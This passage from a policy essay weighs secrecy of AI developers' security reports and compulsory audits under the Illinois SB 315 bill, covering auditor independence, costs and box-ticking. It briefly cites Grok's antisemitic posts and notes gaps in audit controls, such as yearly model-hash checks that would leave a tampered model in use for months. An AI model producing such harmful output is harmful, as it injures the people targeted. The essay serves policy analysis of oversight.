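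This is a good argument for hiding how the controls work, but a weaker one for hiding everything. Experienced insiders already know much of what the annex would contain, so secrecy mainly keeps it from outsiders and new staff. Rough numbers, such as "between 10 and 50 people can reach the weights", would be little help to a thief but would let the public compare companies. Secrecy also makes the public depend on the regulator to notice a weak report, and Delaney and colleagues accept that reporting is useful only to the extent that the regulator can assess it.

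A regulator that holds every developer's annex also becomes a target for theft. The Illinois bill exempts these internal-use reports from freedom of information requests and requires officials to restrict them to people with a specific need to see them. Those officials would have privileged access too, and would need the same kinds of controls as the developers' staff.

### Whether audits should be compulsory

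The main argument for compulsory audits is that without them, developers judge their own work. The law firm Akerman notes that California and New York have no clear way to verify that a developer follows its own plan. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work. After Grok's antisemitic posts, members of Congress had to write to xAI to ask which of its promised checks existed, which an auditor with access to the company's records could have told them.

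The objections in Illinois were mostly about the auditors. John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, said he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor, according to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. Later amendments set out who could do the work. The Illinois General Assembly text requires auditors to demonstrate competence, including experience of working with experts on the safety of frontier models. But there may be few qualified firms, and some of the best experts may already work for the developers.

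The text also bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who hopes to be rehired has a reason to be lenient, as auditors of company accounts do.

An audit also creates a security risk, because the auditors may see unredacted descriptions of a developer's security. Illinois lets developers limit auditors' notes and copies and require them to work on the premises, which reduces this risk but slows the audit.

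Cost is a weak objection to audits for the developers that Illinois covers. They all have revenue above $500 million, so even a $5 million audit would cost them less than 1% of it. The objection is much stronger for small businesses. The Cloud Security Alliance's questionnaire has 320 questions, according to Virtualization Review. If each took two hours to answer with evidence, one employee would need 16 weeks. A firm that rents a chatbot and has one administrator would do better to spend that time removing old accounts.

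Box-ticking is a more serious problem, and the Alliance's own guidelines show how it can happen. One control requires companies to give AI agents only the tools they need, but its four checks for model makers cover users' identities and consent, not agents' tools. An auditor could complete all four and pass a company whose agents can access everything. Another control requires companies to check their models' hashes at least once a year, or more often if the risk is high. With only a yearly check, a tampered model would stay in use for about six months on average. The Alliance separately recommends checking a model's signature whenever the service loads it, which would catch the change much sooner.

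A checklist still helps if it leads a company to discover that it has no list of its administrators. But customers and regulators may mistake a pass for evidence that nobody has tampered with the model. The Illinois audit measures compliance with the law and the developer's own plan, so a developer with weak security could also pass if it had described that security honestly.

Compulsory audits seem worthwhile for the largest developers, since they can afford them and outsiders have few other ways to check their claims. The auditor should have to match every change to live weights with an approval, try to get past the controls, and test the model separately. A compulsory audit of the whole system would rarely be worth the cost for an ordinary business. The bank's internal auditors could do those three checks on the fraud model in a few days, which would benefit its customers more than another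 certificate would.
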